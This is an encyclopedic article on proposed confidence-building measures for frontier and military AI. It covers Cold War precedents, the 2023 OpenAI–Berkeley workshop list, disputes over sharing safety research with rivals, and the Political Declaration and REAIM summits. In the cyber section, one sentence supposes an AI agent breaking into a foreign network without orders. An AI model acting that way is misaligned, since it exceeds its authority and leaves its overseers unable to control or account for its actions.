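# Proposed confidence-building measures for frontier AI since 2023: the lists, their authors and what governments adopted

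## Confidence-building measures and the AI proposals made before 2023

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps, usually voluntary, that states take so that a rival does not misread them and drift into a conflict neither side wanted. Examples include a direct line between two defence ministries and advance notice of a naval exercise. Since 2023, workshops, think tanks, UN researchers, AI companies and governments have drawn up lists of CBMs for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The lists include crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, joint safety tests and labels on synthetic video. They draw heavily on older work on armed forces, first from Cold War diplomacy and then from a small group of papers on military AI published between 2020 and 2022.

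### What counts as a CBM

The UN's disarmament office defines CBMs as "planned procedures" for preventing hostilities, averting escalation, lowering military tension and building trust between countries. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses that wording and adds that CBMs do not address the root causes of a conflict and need not limit what a country develops or adopts in AI.

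The second remark distinguishes CBMs from arms control. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre drew this distinction in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They define arms control as agreements not to research, build, field or use certain weapons, or certain applications of them. Such agreements need a clear boundary and some way to check on the other side, whereas a hotline works without inspections. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), states could prohibit some military uses of AI if they agreed on which ones and could verify compliance, which is difficult with software.

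In practice, some confidence-building measures also set limits. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: A Multilateral Perspective* (Puscas, 2024), a later UNIDIR report, includes a class of "constraint" measures. Its example is the Vienna Document of 1999, which limited military activity rather than arsenals by restricting how often European states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops.

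A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct, whereas a CBM is an action by one state that another can observe. Publishing a set of principles has elements of both. Horowitz and Scharre count it as a CBM because it shows other governments that senior officials have thought about the risks, but they say it has little value unless the state then acts on the principles.

Finally, domestic regulation governs companies and their customers. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, points out that CBMs work between states. A law that requires a developer to report a serious failure to its own government is regulation. If the government then passes the report to a foreign counterpart under an agreed procedure, that exchange is a CBM.

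Shoker and colleagues also supplied the four families under which AI measures now commonly appear:

- Communication and coordination: a hotline on which one government can ask another whether a person or a machine ordered a strike.
- Observation and verification: an invitation to foreign officers to watch trials of an AI-guided drone.
- Cooperation and integration: joint red teaming, in which experts from several countries deliberately try to make a model fail.
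- Transparency: a system card, the public document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, tests and risks.

They adapted these from a UN repository of military CBMs. Puscas lists five groups in the repository, none of them called transparency. The workshop left out two of the five, training and military constraints. Leaving out constraints fits the workshop's view that states are very reluctant to cap their capabilities without a guarantee that adversaries will do the same.

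### The Cold War precedents

In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct telegraph link between their leaders. Puscas records that they used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between warships, gave the navies ways to announce their movements and set up regular consultations. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which included voluntary exchanges of information, notice of major military activities and observers to watch them, and the term "confidence-building measure" entered diplomatic language. Results since then have been mixed. India and China had such measures for their disputed border and still fought there in 2020, although Horowitz and Scharre think the agreements probably reduced the number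 of deaths, because both sides mostly avoided using firearms.

### Accident, inadvertent escalation, unintentional conflict

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both then at the University of Pennsylvania, gave the AI literature much of its vocabulary for these dangers in a 2021 article in *The Washington Quarterly*, "Leading in Artificial Intelligence through Confidence Building Measures". Shoker and colleagues take three terms from it. An accident is a malfunction of the AI system. Inadvertent escalation happens when leaders or operators worsen a tense situation by using a system inappropriately. Unintentional conflict becomes more likely when uncertainty about an algorithm's behaviour stops states from signalling clearly to each other.

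Puscas cites the same article but describes the middle term differently, as an intentional act that provokes an escalation nobody intended. Her version therefore covers cases in which no one misused anything.

A patrol drone that crosses a border during a period of tension can illustrate all three. If its navigation failed, the crossing was an accident. If the state that owns it sent it across deliberately, expecting only a diplomatic protest, and the neighbour mobilised its forces, that state escalated inadvertently in Puscas's sense. If the neighbour cannot tell which happened, it may respond to a software fault as if the other government had ordered the crossing.

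Horowitz and Scharre explain why machines could make such episodes worse even when they work. A human officer can follow an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war, but an autonomous system follows its programming even in situations its programmers never imagined. Once it loses its radio link, nobody can recall it, so it may keep fighting after the politicians have agreed to stop. Rivalry adds to the danger because a military that expects its competitor to field a system early has a reason to cut its own testing short. Both sides can end up lowering their safety standards even if their competition falls short of an arms race.

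### The proposals of 2020 to 2022

Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) asked in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* whether Cold War confidence-building measures (CBMs) could be used again. They thought these measures could offer one model, but after examining the conditions that produced the early CBMs, they concluded that unmodified copies would probably fail. They argued for dialogue because states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the implicit rules of warfare until armed forces have fought with it, and talking may help them learn sooner. Puscas draws from the same article the practical caution that states can build one measure on another only if the first ones create trust.

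Horowitz and Scharre published the fullest list in January 2021. They described thirteen measures and gave a drawback for nearly every one. They presented the measures as ideas to examine and declined to advocate any in particular.

| Measure | What states would do | Drawback the authors name |
|---|---|---|
| Norm promotion | Publish principles for military AI | Principles at odds with conduct ring hollow |
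| Track two dialogue | Let academics meet without committing governments | Low stakes also cap the benefit |
| Military-to-military dialogue | Put questions about each other's systems in private | Hardest when trust is lowest |
| Code of conduct | Write down rules for adopting military AI | Talks can collapse or split into rival forums |
| Public emphasis on testing | Have leaders stress test and evaluation | Practice may not match the words |
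| Openness about testing | Publish procedures, keep technical details secret | Adversaries learn to field better systems |
| Testing standards | Agree on what good testing involves | Adversaries' systems become more reliable |
| Shared civilian research on AI safety | Fund joint science, as with Apollo–Soyuz in 1975 | The knowledge carries over to weapons |
| Autonomous incidents agreement | Set rules for encounters between autonomous systems | States may gain by defecting |
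| Marking | Show a system's autonomy by paint, lights or radio | A trusted but misread signal can do harm |
| Off-limits areas | Keep autonomous systems out of disputed zones | Staying out may seem to weaken a claim |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Rule out automatic launch | A state that fears decapitation loses assured retaliation |
| No uninhabited nuclear launch platforms | Keep crews on nuclear-armed bombers and submarines | Some states may want them for a second strike |

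The objection to the testing measures is that, if they succeed, an adversary's weapons will break down less often and so fight better. Horowitz and Scharre leave each government to judge whether a reliable enemy system is more dangerous than an unreliable one. The last row of the table fits poorly among confidence-building measures, because a promise never to field a class of weapon is arms control by Horowitz and Scharre's own definition.

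Their best-known idea is the "international autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the naval agreement of 1972. States would agree on how their uncrewed aircraft and vessels behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through military channels, possibly with a hotline for incidents in progress. The proposal also draws on maritime prize law, the centuries-old rules for warships and privateers that operated far from any higher command, as autonomous drones do.

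The scheme is attractive because other states could check compliance by watching whether a drone keeps its distance, without needing access to its code. Some rules might be self-enforcing. If every state announced that its autonomous systems would fire only when fired upon, none would have reason to shoot first unless it wanted a fight. One government could start by announcing a rule on its own, which would give others a reason to adopt it too.

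Horowitz and Scharre report historical reasons for doubt. In the First World War, submarines could not obey prize law without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. As a hopeful sign, they cite a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in China's People's Liberation Army, recommended US–China CBMs that would extend to military AI, giving the 1972 agreement as his example. A year after Horowitz and Scharre's paper came out, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022) reported favourably on the paper's proposals alongside China's UN position paper on military AI.

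Also in January 2021, *How Joe Biden can use confidence-building measures for military uses of AI* (Horowitz and Kahn 2021) urged the incoming US administration to foster international cooperation on military AI to make inadvertent war less likely. Horowitz and Kahn argued that it could do so while still pursuing American military leadership. Shoker and colleagues draw on the pair's *Washington Quarterly* article, published later that year, for the point that CBMs can start small and grow into formal rules. The Atlantic Council's *Build Cooperation Cycles, Not Security Spirals* (2021) was part of a wider argument in Washington and gave the same advice for great-power rivalry in general, recommending less reliance on military buildup and more on CBMs.

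The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by the US Congress, published its final report in March 2021. Shoker and colleagues cite the report's fourth chapter among the explicit calls for CBMs.

In UNIDIR's 2022 framing paper, Puscas proposed mapping the risks of military AI first, then bringing states, companies and researchers together to see which CBMs were realistic. She suggested that states might begin with one dangerous area, such as nuclear operations, or with something broad, such as guidelines for securing AI systems against hackers. She described only one measure in detail, Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement. She also noted that military AI, unlike biological weapons and outer space, had no treaty around which CBMs could form, which left few multilateral channels for discussing them.

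### Uptake, and why the subject was armed forces

Governments can adopt a measure at three levels: domestic only, with no foreign state taking part; among partners, when allies or like-minded states adopt it together; and between rivals, when states that fear each other do so. CBMs exist for the third case, which is by far the hardest to achieve.

By the end of 2022, there were AI examples of the two easier grades of measure, domestic steps and steps among partners. The US Defense Department adopted five principles for its own AI in early 2020, and NATO adopted a strategy containing six principles in October 2021. The closest equivalent between rivals was a set of eleven Guiding Principles on autonomous weapons, which came out of UN talks in 2019. Puscas says that these are not international norms, and they did not set up a hotline or any reporting between governments. The US Political Declaration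 on military AI did not come until February 2023.

Only one of Horowitz and Scharre's thirteen measures, shared research on AI safety, was civilian. The rest concerned armed forces, as did the requests in the other papers. Confidence-building measures came from military diplomacy, and so did some of the people proposing them. Scharre, for example, had led the Pentagon working group that drafted its directive on autonomy in weapons. UNIDIR focused on military AI because Puscas saw more existing work on the safety of civilian AI and wanted to fill the gap. Military measures were also more practical, because governments command their own armed forces and can make promises on their behalf more easily than for a private laboratory.

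The technology of the time also shaped these proposals. These authors worried about AI that steered drones, sorted radar returns or advised commanders, and hardly mentioned language models. Horowitz and Scharre cite a critical article about GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to support their claim that AI systems cannot grasp broad guidance. Their most developed measure depends on watching a machine move through the air or water, and observers have nothing comparable to watch when a general-purpose model runs on a company's servers.

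Chatbots appeared in the arguments for CBMs before they changed the measures proposed. In March 2023, CNAS's *U.S. and China Can Show World Leadership by Safeguarding Military AI* cited the hurried release of chatbots by Microsoft and Google as a warning against rushing an unproven technology, but the shared CBMs it recommended to Washington and Beijing were still for military AI.

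## August 2023: the OpenAI and Berkeley workshop list for foundation models

Five months after CNAS used chatbots as a warning about military AI, OpenAI published a list of confidence-building measures for the models behind chatbots. The list appeared on 1 August 2023 in the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI's Geopolitics Team had hosted with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, a research group at the University of California. It covered foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, for example, ran on adapted versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

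### How the workshop produced its list

Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society heard presentations and then designed possible confidence-building measures in breakout groups. Sarah Shoker of OpenAI and Andrew Reddie of Berkeley wrote up the results with 21 co-authors. Ten of the 23 worked at AI companies and none lists a government as an employer, although some participants chose to stay anonymous. The authors state that the claims do not represent the views of their organisations, so the paper does not commit any of those companies to the measures.

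Shoker and colleagues had two main reasons for preferring CBMs to a treaty. First, UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons cover only what the forum identifies as a weapon, which leaves out a text generator even if it could change the course of a conflict. Second, foundation models develop quickly and developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so it helps that states can rewrite or abandon a voluntary measure more easily than a treaty. The participants looked for measures against human rights abuses, the spread of unconventional weapons, and escalation that begins with misperception.

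The list has six items in the abstract and seven in the introduction, which separates collaborative red teaming from table-top exercises. Reddie, Shoker and Walker used six again in a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Seven is the more useful count because red teaming tests a model, while table-top exercises test how people would behave in a crisis.

The proceedings also include the idea, left out of both counts, that states could publish their procedures for testing and approving AI systems, or simply name the officials who must approve the most worrying ones. Naming the officials would reveal almost nothing about the technology.

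### Hotlines and incident sharing

Participants saw two kinds of confusion that better communication could clear up, one of which is about whether content is real. In March 2022, a fake video circulated of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, telling his soldiers to surrender. Shoker and colleagues expected harder cases, such as a fake caller who can hold a conversation, or a series of forgeries that someone releases between real events to build a false history. The workshop therefore proposed content provenance and watermarks, which could help governments trace AI-generated material, although a determined forger can remove or fake a watermark.

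The other confusion is over whether a person or a machine made a decision. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. According to the proceedings, the ship's Aegis air-defence system at first misidentified the airliner as a military aircraft. The commander of a nearby ship correctly judged that it was civilian but said nothing because he thought the Aegis was more reliable than he was. The system later corrected itself, but the crew of the Vincennes kept to the first identification. A foreign government watching would struggle to tell how much the machine was to blame.

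With a hotline, one government could ask the other directly, and both could explain beforehand which actions they would treat as a grave provocation. But a hotline only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese spy balloon had travelled across the United States, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) refused a hotline call from the US defense secretary, Lloyd Austin. Researchers disagreed about the reason. Some thought the PLA saw confidence-building measures as a disadvantage and as a way of making increasingly brazen behaviour seem normal. Another pointed to a habit within the Chinese system of avoiding blame for mistakes.

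A hotline for AI emergencies would have the same trouble, whichever explanation is right. Shoker and colleagues concede that hotlines may work only between parties who agree on the risks of foundation models and the value of CBMs. They hope that incident sharing and joint exercises will produce this agreement, but they note that even a simulation can be hard to organise when trust is low, so measures meant to build trust need some trust to begin with. A third military power could make matters worse, since it might gain from exploiting a crisis conversation between the other two.

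The workshop suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, possibly focusing on unusual vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Incident sharing comes from fields such as aviation and healthcare, where organisations report accidents and near misses so that others can avoid them. Military technology has contributed to accidents too. In 2017, the destroyer USS John S McCain collided with another ship off Singapore, killing ten sailors, partly because new touchscreen controls confused the crew. A government could use the proposed database to check whether a rival's alarming action resembled a known malfunction before treating it as deliberate. Two public databases of AI incidents already existed in 2023, but they relied mainly on journalism.

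The participants could not agree on what counts as an incident. They suggested a possible distinction between a dangerous new capability, such as designing a biochemical agent, and large-scale misuse, such as a disinformation campaign. The distinction affects how willing anyone would be to report, because rivals could learn what a model can do from a report of a dangerous capability, whereas a report of a disinformation campaign is mostly about the people who ran it.

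They also did not settle why a company would take part, how others could trust its reports, or how it could protect trade secrets and users' privacy. Other industries partly address these problems by removing names from reports, using a trusted intermediary or signing non-disclosure agreements. For a permanent arrangement, the participants looked to computer emergency response teams, which collect reports of cyberattacks and coordinate the response. An office modeled on these teams could receive the reports, but it would still need money and enough staff to check them, and it is still unclear why a company would admit a failure to its competitors.

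Reddie, Shoker and Walker describe incident sharing as an exchange between AI companies. Such an exchange could make models safer, but it becomes a confidence-building measure between states only when the information reaches a foreign government or a developer in a rival country.

### System cards and joint exercises

A system card is a developer's public account of a model. It addresses mistaken beliefs about what the model can do without giving readers access to the model or enough detail to copy it. For military systems, Shoker and colleagues want the cards to cover how operators work with the system and whether they rely on it too much, because outsiders would need this information to interpret an accident. They cite a 2021 UN report that described a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone as a lethal autonomous weapon in use in Libya. Specialists argued over this description, partly because outsiders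 could not establish how the operators and the drone had worked together.

Outsiders also have trouble checking a card. Cards often describe the base model, but the public usually gets only the version that has had further safety training, so outsiders cannot confirm the card's claims by testing it. The problem is worse between adversaries, who may have reasons to exaggerate or understate a model's abilities. Many cards are also posted on software sites that policymakers rarely visit, and people outside machine learning can find them hard to read.

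Shoker and colleagues think that accurate information generally favours stability, but they acknowledge exceptions. Better sensors, for example, might reveal the submarines a country depends on for nuclear retaliation.

The proceedings propose collaborative red teaming as a remedy for unverifiable cards. Red teaming a foundation model often means finding out what it can do, whereas cyber red teams look for flaws in software. It requires little knowledge of machine learning, so officials could take part and see the risks for themselves. The proceedings point to a public test of several companies' models planned for DEF CON, a hacker conference, in 2023, and to Locked Shields, an annual exercise hosted by NATO's cyber defence centre, which drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. These events show that large exercises are practical, but not that rivals would let each other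 probe their best models, because the first was an American public event and the second belongs to an alliance.

Table-top exercises are less demanding. Participants talk through an imagined crisis and learn about each other's emergency procedures without opening a model to inspection. Rivals could hold them through track two, among experts who do not speak for their governments. Shoker and colleagues suggest that international bodies, including UNIDIR and NATO's centre, host joint exercises. They add that a table-top exercise can also count as training, a category in the UN's repository that the workshop otherwise left out.

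### Sharing datasets and evaluations

The workshop proposed that AI companies share datasets of dangerous or unethical requests and use them to test whether their models refuse. For international security, the datasets could include requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharing them would give companies a common benchmark and let small developers that cannot hire many outside experts use the work of larger ones. Exchanges between countries would also be evidence that foreign developers take the risk of weapons proliferation seriously.

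Export law is one obstacle to testing. American arms regulations restrict what anyone may tell foreigners about certain technologies, including some with civilian uses, so many laboratories test only with information that the rules do not cover. Their tests may therefore miss some of the most dangerous knowledge. Refusals are also limited, because developers can train a model to refuse only what they already know to be dangerous. If models begin to discover new compounds, no existing dataset will cover them.

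Shoker and colleagues see this as a reason to start early. The information in such datasets is public, though sometimes hard to find, and they expect exchanging such datasets to become riskier if models play a larger part in biochemical discovery.

Participants suggested several bodies to run these measures, from new offices inside existing agencies to an international institution. Two breakout groups independently compared such an institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, a comparison the proceedings call "potentially problematic". States that accepted monitoring might receive access to testing facilities, then to data and subsidies. This offer would appeal least to the United States and China, which already have plenty of data. A month later, Reddie, Shoker and Walker acknowledged that all six measures still lacked a route to adoption, including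 timelines, a division of work between companies and governments, and staff with the authority to run them.

### Can states share safety research without sharing capability?

Shoker and colleagues base the workshop's case for cooperation between rivals on the observation that developers can improve a model's performance without making it much safer. For example, the ability to explain nuclear physics is a capability, while refusing to give details of bomb-building is a safety measure. States dislike revealing or limiting their capabilities, but if safety and performance are "two different research streams", they can cooperate on safety and keep their work on performance to themselves. Shoker and colleagues add that companies know this, which is why they are often willing to publish their research on evaluations and provenance.

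The argument does not show that safety can improve without improving performance, which is what a state needs to know when deciding what to give a rival. Performance may well rise while safety stands still, but that does not establish the reverse. The companies' behaviour does not settle the question either, because they can withhold any safety work that would help a competitor, which makes their published work a poor guide to the rest.

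RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) makes the most direct case against separation, although it concerns general cooperation with China and does not mention the workshop. One of its examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The technique can instil the values of the Chinese Communist Party as easily as American ones. A test of how well a model can help with cyberattacks could become material for training it to do so. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, largely so that developers can show it is safe, but in a few cases their discoveries have inspired more efficient designs. These would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the most advanced chips.

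RLHF, an important technique, is an awkward example for the workshop because it belongs to both safety and performance research. The proceedings mention it as a method developers use to refine their public models, which tend to be safer than the base versions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) names it as a method that improves safety and performance together.

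RAND also objects that an army is more likely to use a more controllable model, a concern that would remain even if the streams were fully separate. The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s but later withheld the technology from Pakistan, partly because officials feared that having it would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness. Similarly, China might put AI that was somewhat safer but still unreliable into military systems. RAND considers the reply that Chinese researchers will discover most of these methods anyway, and answers that even a few months' lead could matter.

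*Safetywashing* (2024) also provides some statistical evidence. It compares dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to measure how safe a model is, and finds that many of the benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the amount of computing power used in training. More capable models therefore generally look safer on those tests, which undermines a simple reading of the workshop's premise. But the correlation does not show that sharing a safety test would help a rival build a stronger model. The study proposes reserving the term "safety research" for goals that researchers can show to be separate from general capability. On that view, states would have to establish the separation for each piece of work before relying on it.

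Bucknall and colleagues come closest to doing this. Robert Trager, who co-wrote the 2023 proceedings, is also the last-named author of their paper. They examine four areas of technical work for four dangers of cooperating with a rival: it may advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. The table lists their findings beside the closest proposals from the workshop.

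| Area | Nearest workshop proposal | What a rival might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about models and hardware | Provenance and watermarks | Details of hardware and site security, or a chance to plant a backdoor |
| Protocols that record agreed practice | Incident sharing | Little technical knowledge, but a chance to bend standards in its favour |
| Shared computers and software | Access to testing facilities as an incentive | Tools and computing power that also serve capability research |
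| Evaluations | Red teaming, dataset and evaluation sharing | Methods that raise performance, a target to train towards, or access to the models under test |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations. The workshop's evidence was that companies willingly publish research on provenance and on evaluations, and this judgement supports only the provenance half. Evaluators often have to draw out a model's best performance, and what they learn may improve the model in ordinary use. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing and also produced much better results on many tasks. Even without such techniques, a precise test for a dangerous ability gives a developer who wants that ability a way to measure progress.

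Bucknall and colleagues leave room for rivals to work on tests for false or biased content, on the software that runs evaluations, or on ways to make test results more reliable. These choices are safer, but they leave out the weapons-related tests that interested the workshop.

*Position: The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises a different concern about dual use. It argues that the methods developers use to align models, or make them behave as intended, already serve censorship and manipulation. This endangers a government's own citizens more than its rivals. The concern applies to the exchange of refusal datasets, because developers who can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents can use the same methods for questions about a protest. The workshop had counted human rights abuses among the harms it wanted to reduce. The paper supports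 continued alignment research and calls for better auditing and for competition between models.

Replies to these objections have mostly been general. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a scientific statement on which technical problems to study first, says that sharing much of this research often benefits every party at "little to no competitive cost". It gives this as a reason for international coordination but does not examine cases where a safety method also improves a model.

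The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, thinks that methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or escaping human control, would be among the most valuable things for the United States and China to share. But it concedes more to the critics: it sees a "fine line" in some areas between learning how to test for an ability and learning how to build it, and calls the necessary talks "delicate but doable". Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* still makes the workshop's assumption, and recommends a regular dialogue in which the two sides share their evaluations and their techniques for reducing specific risks.

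The separation argument is therefore too broad for the list it supports. Hotlines and table-top exercises hardly depend on it, since neither requires anyone to share research. Incident sharing depends on it only where a report describes a new capability, and RAND itself suggests incident reporting and risk-management protocols as safer subjects for talks with China. Red teaming and the exchange of evaluations depend on it most, but the evidence for it is weakest in those cases.

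### The decision to leave out cyber risks

In a footnote, Shoker and colleagues exclude cyber risks because other bodies were already dealing with them. They cite the Tallinn Manuals, in which legal experts explain how international law applies to cyber operations, along with NATO's statements on what counts as cyber war and UN work on norms for state behaviour in cyberspace. They conclude that the topic deserves its own forum. They still take their model for an incident office from cybersecurity, and suggest that the Locked Shields exercise could use foundation models to explore possible cyber vulnerabilities.

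By 2026 the exclusion was much harder to defend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats cyberattacks as part of the safety of general-purpose AI. It recommends harder tests of offensive ability that keep pace with frontier systems, and tools that help defenders repair vulnerabilities faster. It also recommends monitoring groups of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) for coordinated misuse, and shared reporting of serious cyber incidents involving AI.

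The older forums the workshop relied on dealt mainly with how states should behave in cyberspace. They do not meet the needs of two governments that want to compare tests of a commercial model, or of a government that must explain that an AI agent broke into a foreign network without orders. The workshop wanted hotlines to resolve confusion over who made a decision, and that confusion can arise from a network intrusion as easily as from a missile launch. An agreement that copied the 2023 list and its footnote would not cover such an intrusion.

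Putting cyber back on the list would make it more relevant, but cyber material is some of the hardest to share. RAND's example of a safety test that could also serve as training material is a cyber evaluation. Bucknall and colleagues note that researchers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate the danger AI poses to it, knowledge that few governments would share with a rival. Of the workshop's measures, incident sharing would probably extend to cyber most easily, because a government can report what happened without handing over its tests. The two governments would first have to agree on what counts as an incident.

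## 2023–2026: lists for military AI and how they differ from lists for general-purpose models

The workshop's list needed no government's endorsement, but dozens of governments endorsed lists of measures for military AI between February 2023 and February 2026. These lists came from two diplomatic efforts that began in The Hague in the same week. The United States led one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The Netherlands and South Korea started the other, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

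### The Political Declaration

The US State Department released a first version of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, and no other country publicly joined it. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) describes this as the draft's main failing. American diplomats then negotiated new wording with other governments. Support grew from 32 states on 1 November 2023 to 54 by March 2024, counting the United States.

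The Declaration contains ten measures. The first is that armed forces should adopt the principles and put them into practice. In March 2024 the endorsing states divided the other nine among three working groups. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) lists the groups' leaders.

| Working group | Leaders | What states should do |
|---|---|---|
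| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses; test it rigorously throughout its life; build in safeguards, such as a way to switch it off |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Train users in the system's limits; let defence staff audit its methods, data sources and documentation; take appropriate care in developing and using it |
| Oversight | Austria | Take steps such as legal reviews; have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications; minimise unintended bias |

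Nearly all of this happens inside one state. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the declaration's text with a commentary. Shawn Steene had helped to develop the declaration at the Pentagon. Steene and Jenks explain that the auditing measure gives no rights to anyone outside a state's own defence establishment. A worried neighbouring state would learn only that the other state says it audits its systems.

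The parts that work as confidence-building measures are among the six commitments at the end. Endorsing states promise to make their support public, to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, and to keep discussing military AI with each other. Depp thought the revision had dropped the promise of further talks, but the text that Steene and Jenks reproduce includes it.

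The revision dropped a sentence from the February draft saying that states should keep human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Depp, many prospective signatories feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them.

More than half of the Declaration's endorsers were European. Japan, Australia, South Korea and Singapore also joined, as did Libya and the Dominican Republic. China, Russia and North Korea did not, according to Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use*, and neither did India, Pakistan and Israel, according to Depp. Of the nine states with nuclear weapons, only the United States, Britain and France took part. The Declaration counts as adoption by partners, but not by the governments with which the United States was most likely to have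 a dangerous misunderstanding.

In March 2024 the State Department held a two-day follow-up meeting for 161 participants from 60 countries, 14 of which came as observers, according to Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Pentagon staff demonstrated an online toolkit for putting such principles into practice, and the delegates planned to meet again a year later. The process stopped after the Trump administration took office, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*.

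CNAS (2025) argued that the new administration could still carry the Declaration forward because the work behind it had been largely nonpartisan, but American policy moved the other way. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), a speech to a UN committee, the United States claimed to set the "global gold standard" for responsible military use while rejecting global governance of AI. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 allows "any lawful use" and, as Just Security points out, mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle. Fudan University (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and replaced the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject. The Declaration has no expiry date, so its endorsers can go on following it even though the US government, which convened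 them, has lost interest.

### The REAIM summits and the Global Commission

The REAIM summits bring together governments, companies, academics and campaigners, and each has ended with a non-binding text. More than 50 countries endorsed the first text, the Call to Action of February 2023. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, includes both the United States and China among them. Carnegie Council (2024) also says that China endorsed the Call. A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, leaves China out of the 2023 endorsers, but it treats the first two summits as if they had produced a single text.

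In September 2024, 96 countries attended the second summit in Seoul, and 61, including the United States, endorsed its Blueprint for Action. The Blueprint's 20 points (REAIM, 2024) name AI-enabled decision support for combat operations as one of several uses that deserve special attention. Only one point mentions confidence-building measures, and it encourages states to develop them without describing any. RSIS (2025) warned that the document would achieve little unless countries committed resources to it.

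The Seoul Blueprint repeats the nuclear sentence from the Declaration's first draft almost word for word, but adds a clause preserving the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. That clause probably made the sentence easier for states without nuclear weapons to accept. China did not endorse the Blueprint, mainly because of the nuclear sentence, according to Just Security. Two months later, however, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

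The Dutch government had meanwhile set up a Global Commission of experts (GC REAIM) to turn the summits' principles into guidance. Its chair, Byung-se Yun, and 17 commissioners published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The commissioners included the American Michael Horowitz and the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng, but they spoke for themselves, so the report does not represent either government's position. Ministries from Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and Spain commented on drafts, and the acknowledgements list no American or Chinese ministry.

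RSIS summarises the Commission's five core recommendations:

- Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
- Adopt national policies that keep humans responsible throughout a system's life.
- Negotiate a binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- Create a permanent forum for dialogue.
- Build a central network of experts to help states that lack the skills.

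RSIS judges that only the first two reached Pathways to Action, the text governments agreed at the third summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The permanent forum would have been the most useful of the five for building confidence, because governments could have raised concerns there without waiting for the next summit. RSIS suspects that states did not want to pay for another institution, and thinks that nuclear-armed states rejected any conditions on their arsenals. The second explanation is incomplete, because the United States, Britain and France had accepted the nuclear sentence in Seoul.

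Leaving the sentence out did not regain China's support. Of the 85 countries at the summit, 35 endorsed the text on the day, and neither China nor the United States was among them. By July, the list kept by Spain's foreign ministry (*A Coruña Declaration*, 2026) had grown to 45. It includes Pakistan, which had stayed out of the Political Declaration, but not India. The closest to a pair of rivals on the list are Greece and Turkey, which are NATO allies.

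| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, revised November 2023 | 54 by March 2024 | Led it | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| *Responsible by Design*, September 2025 | None sought; a report by experts | No official position | No official position |
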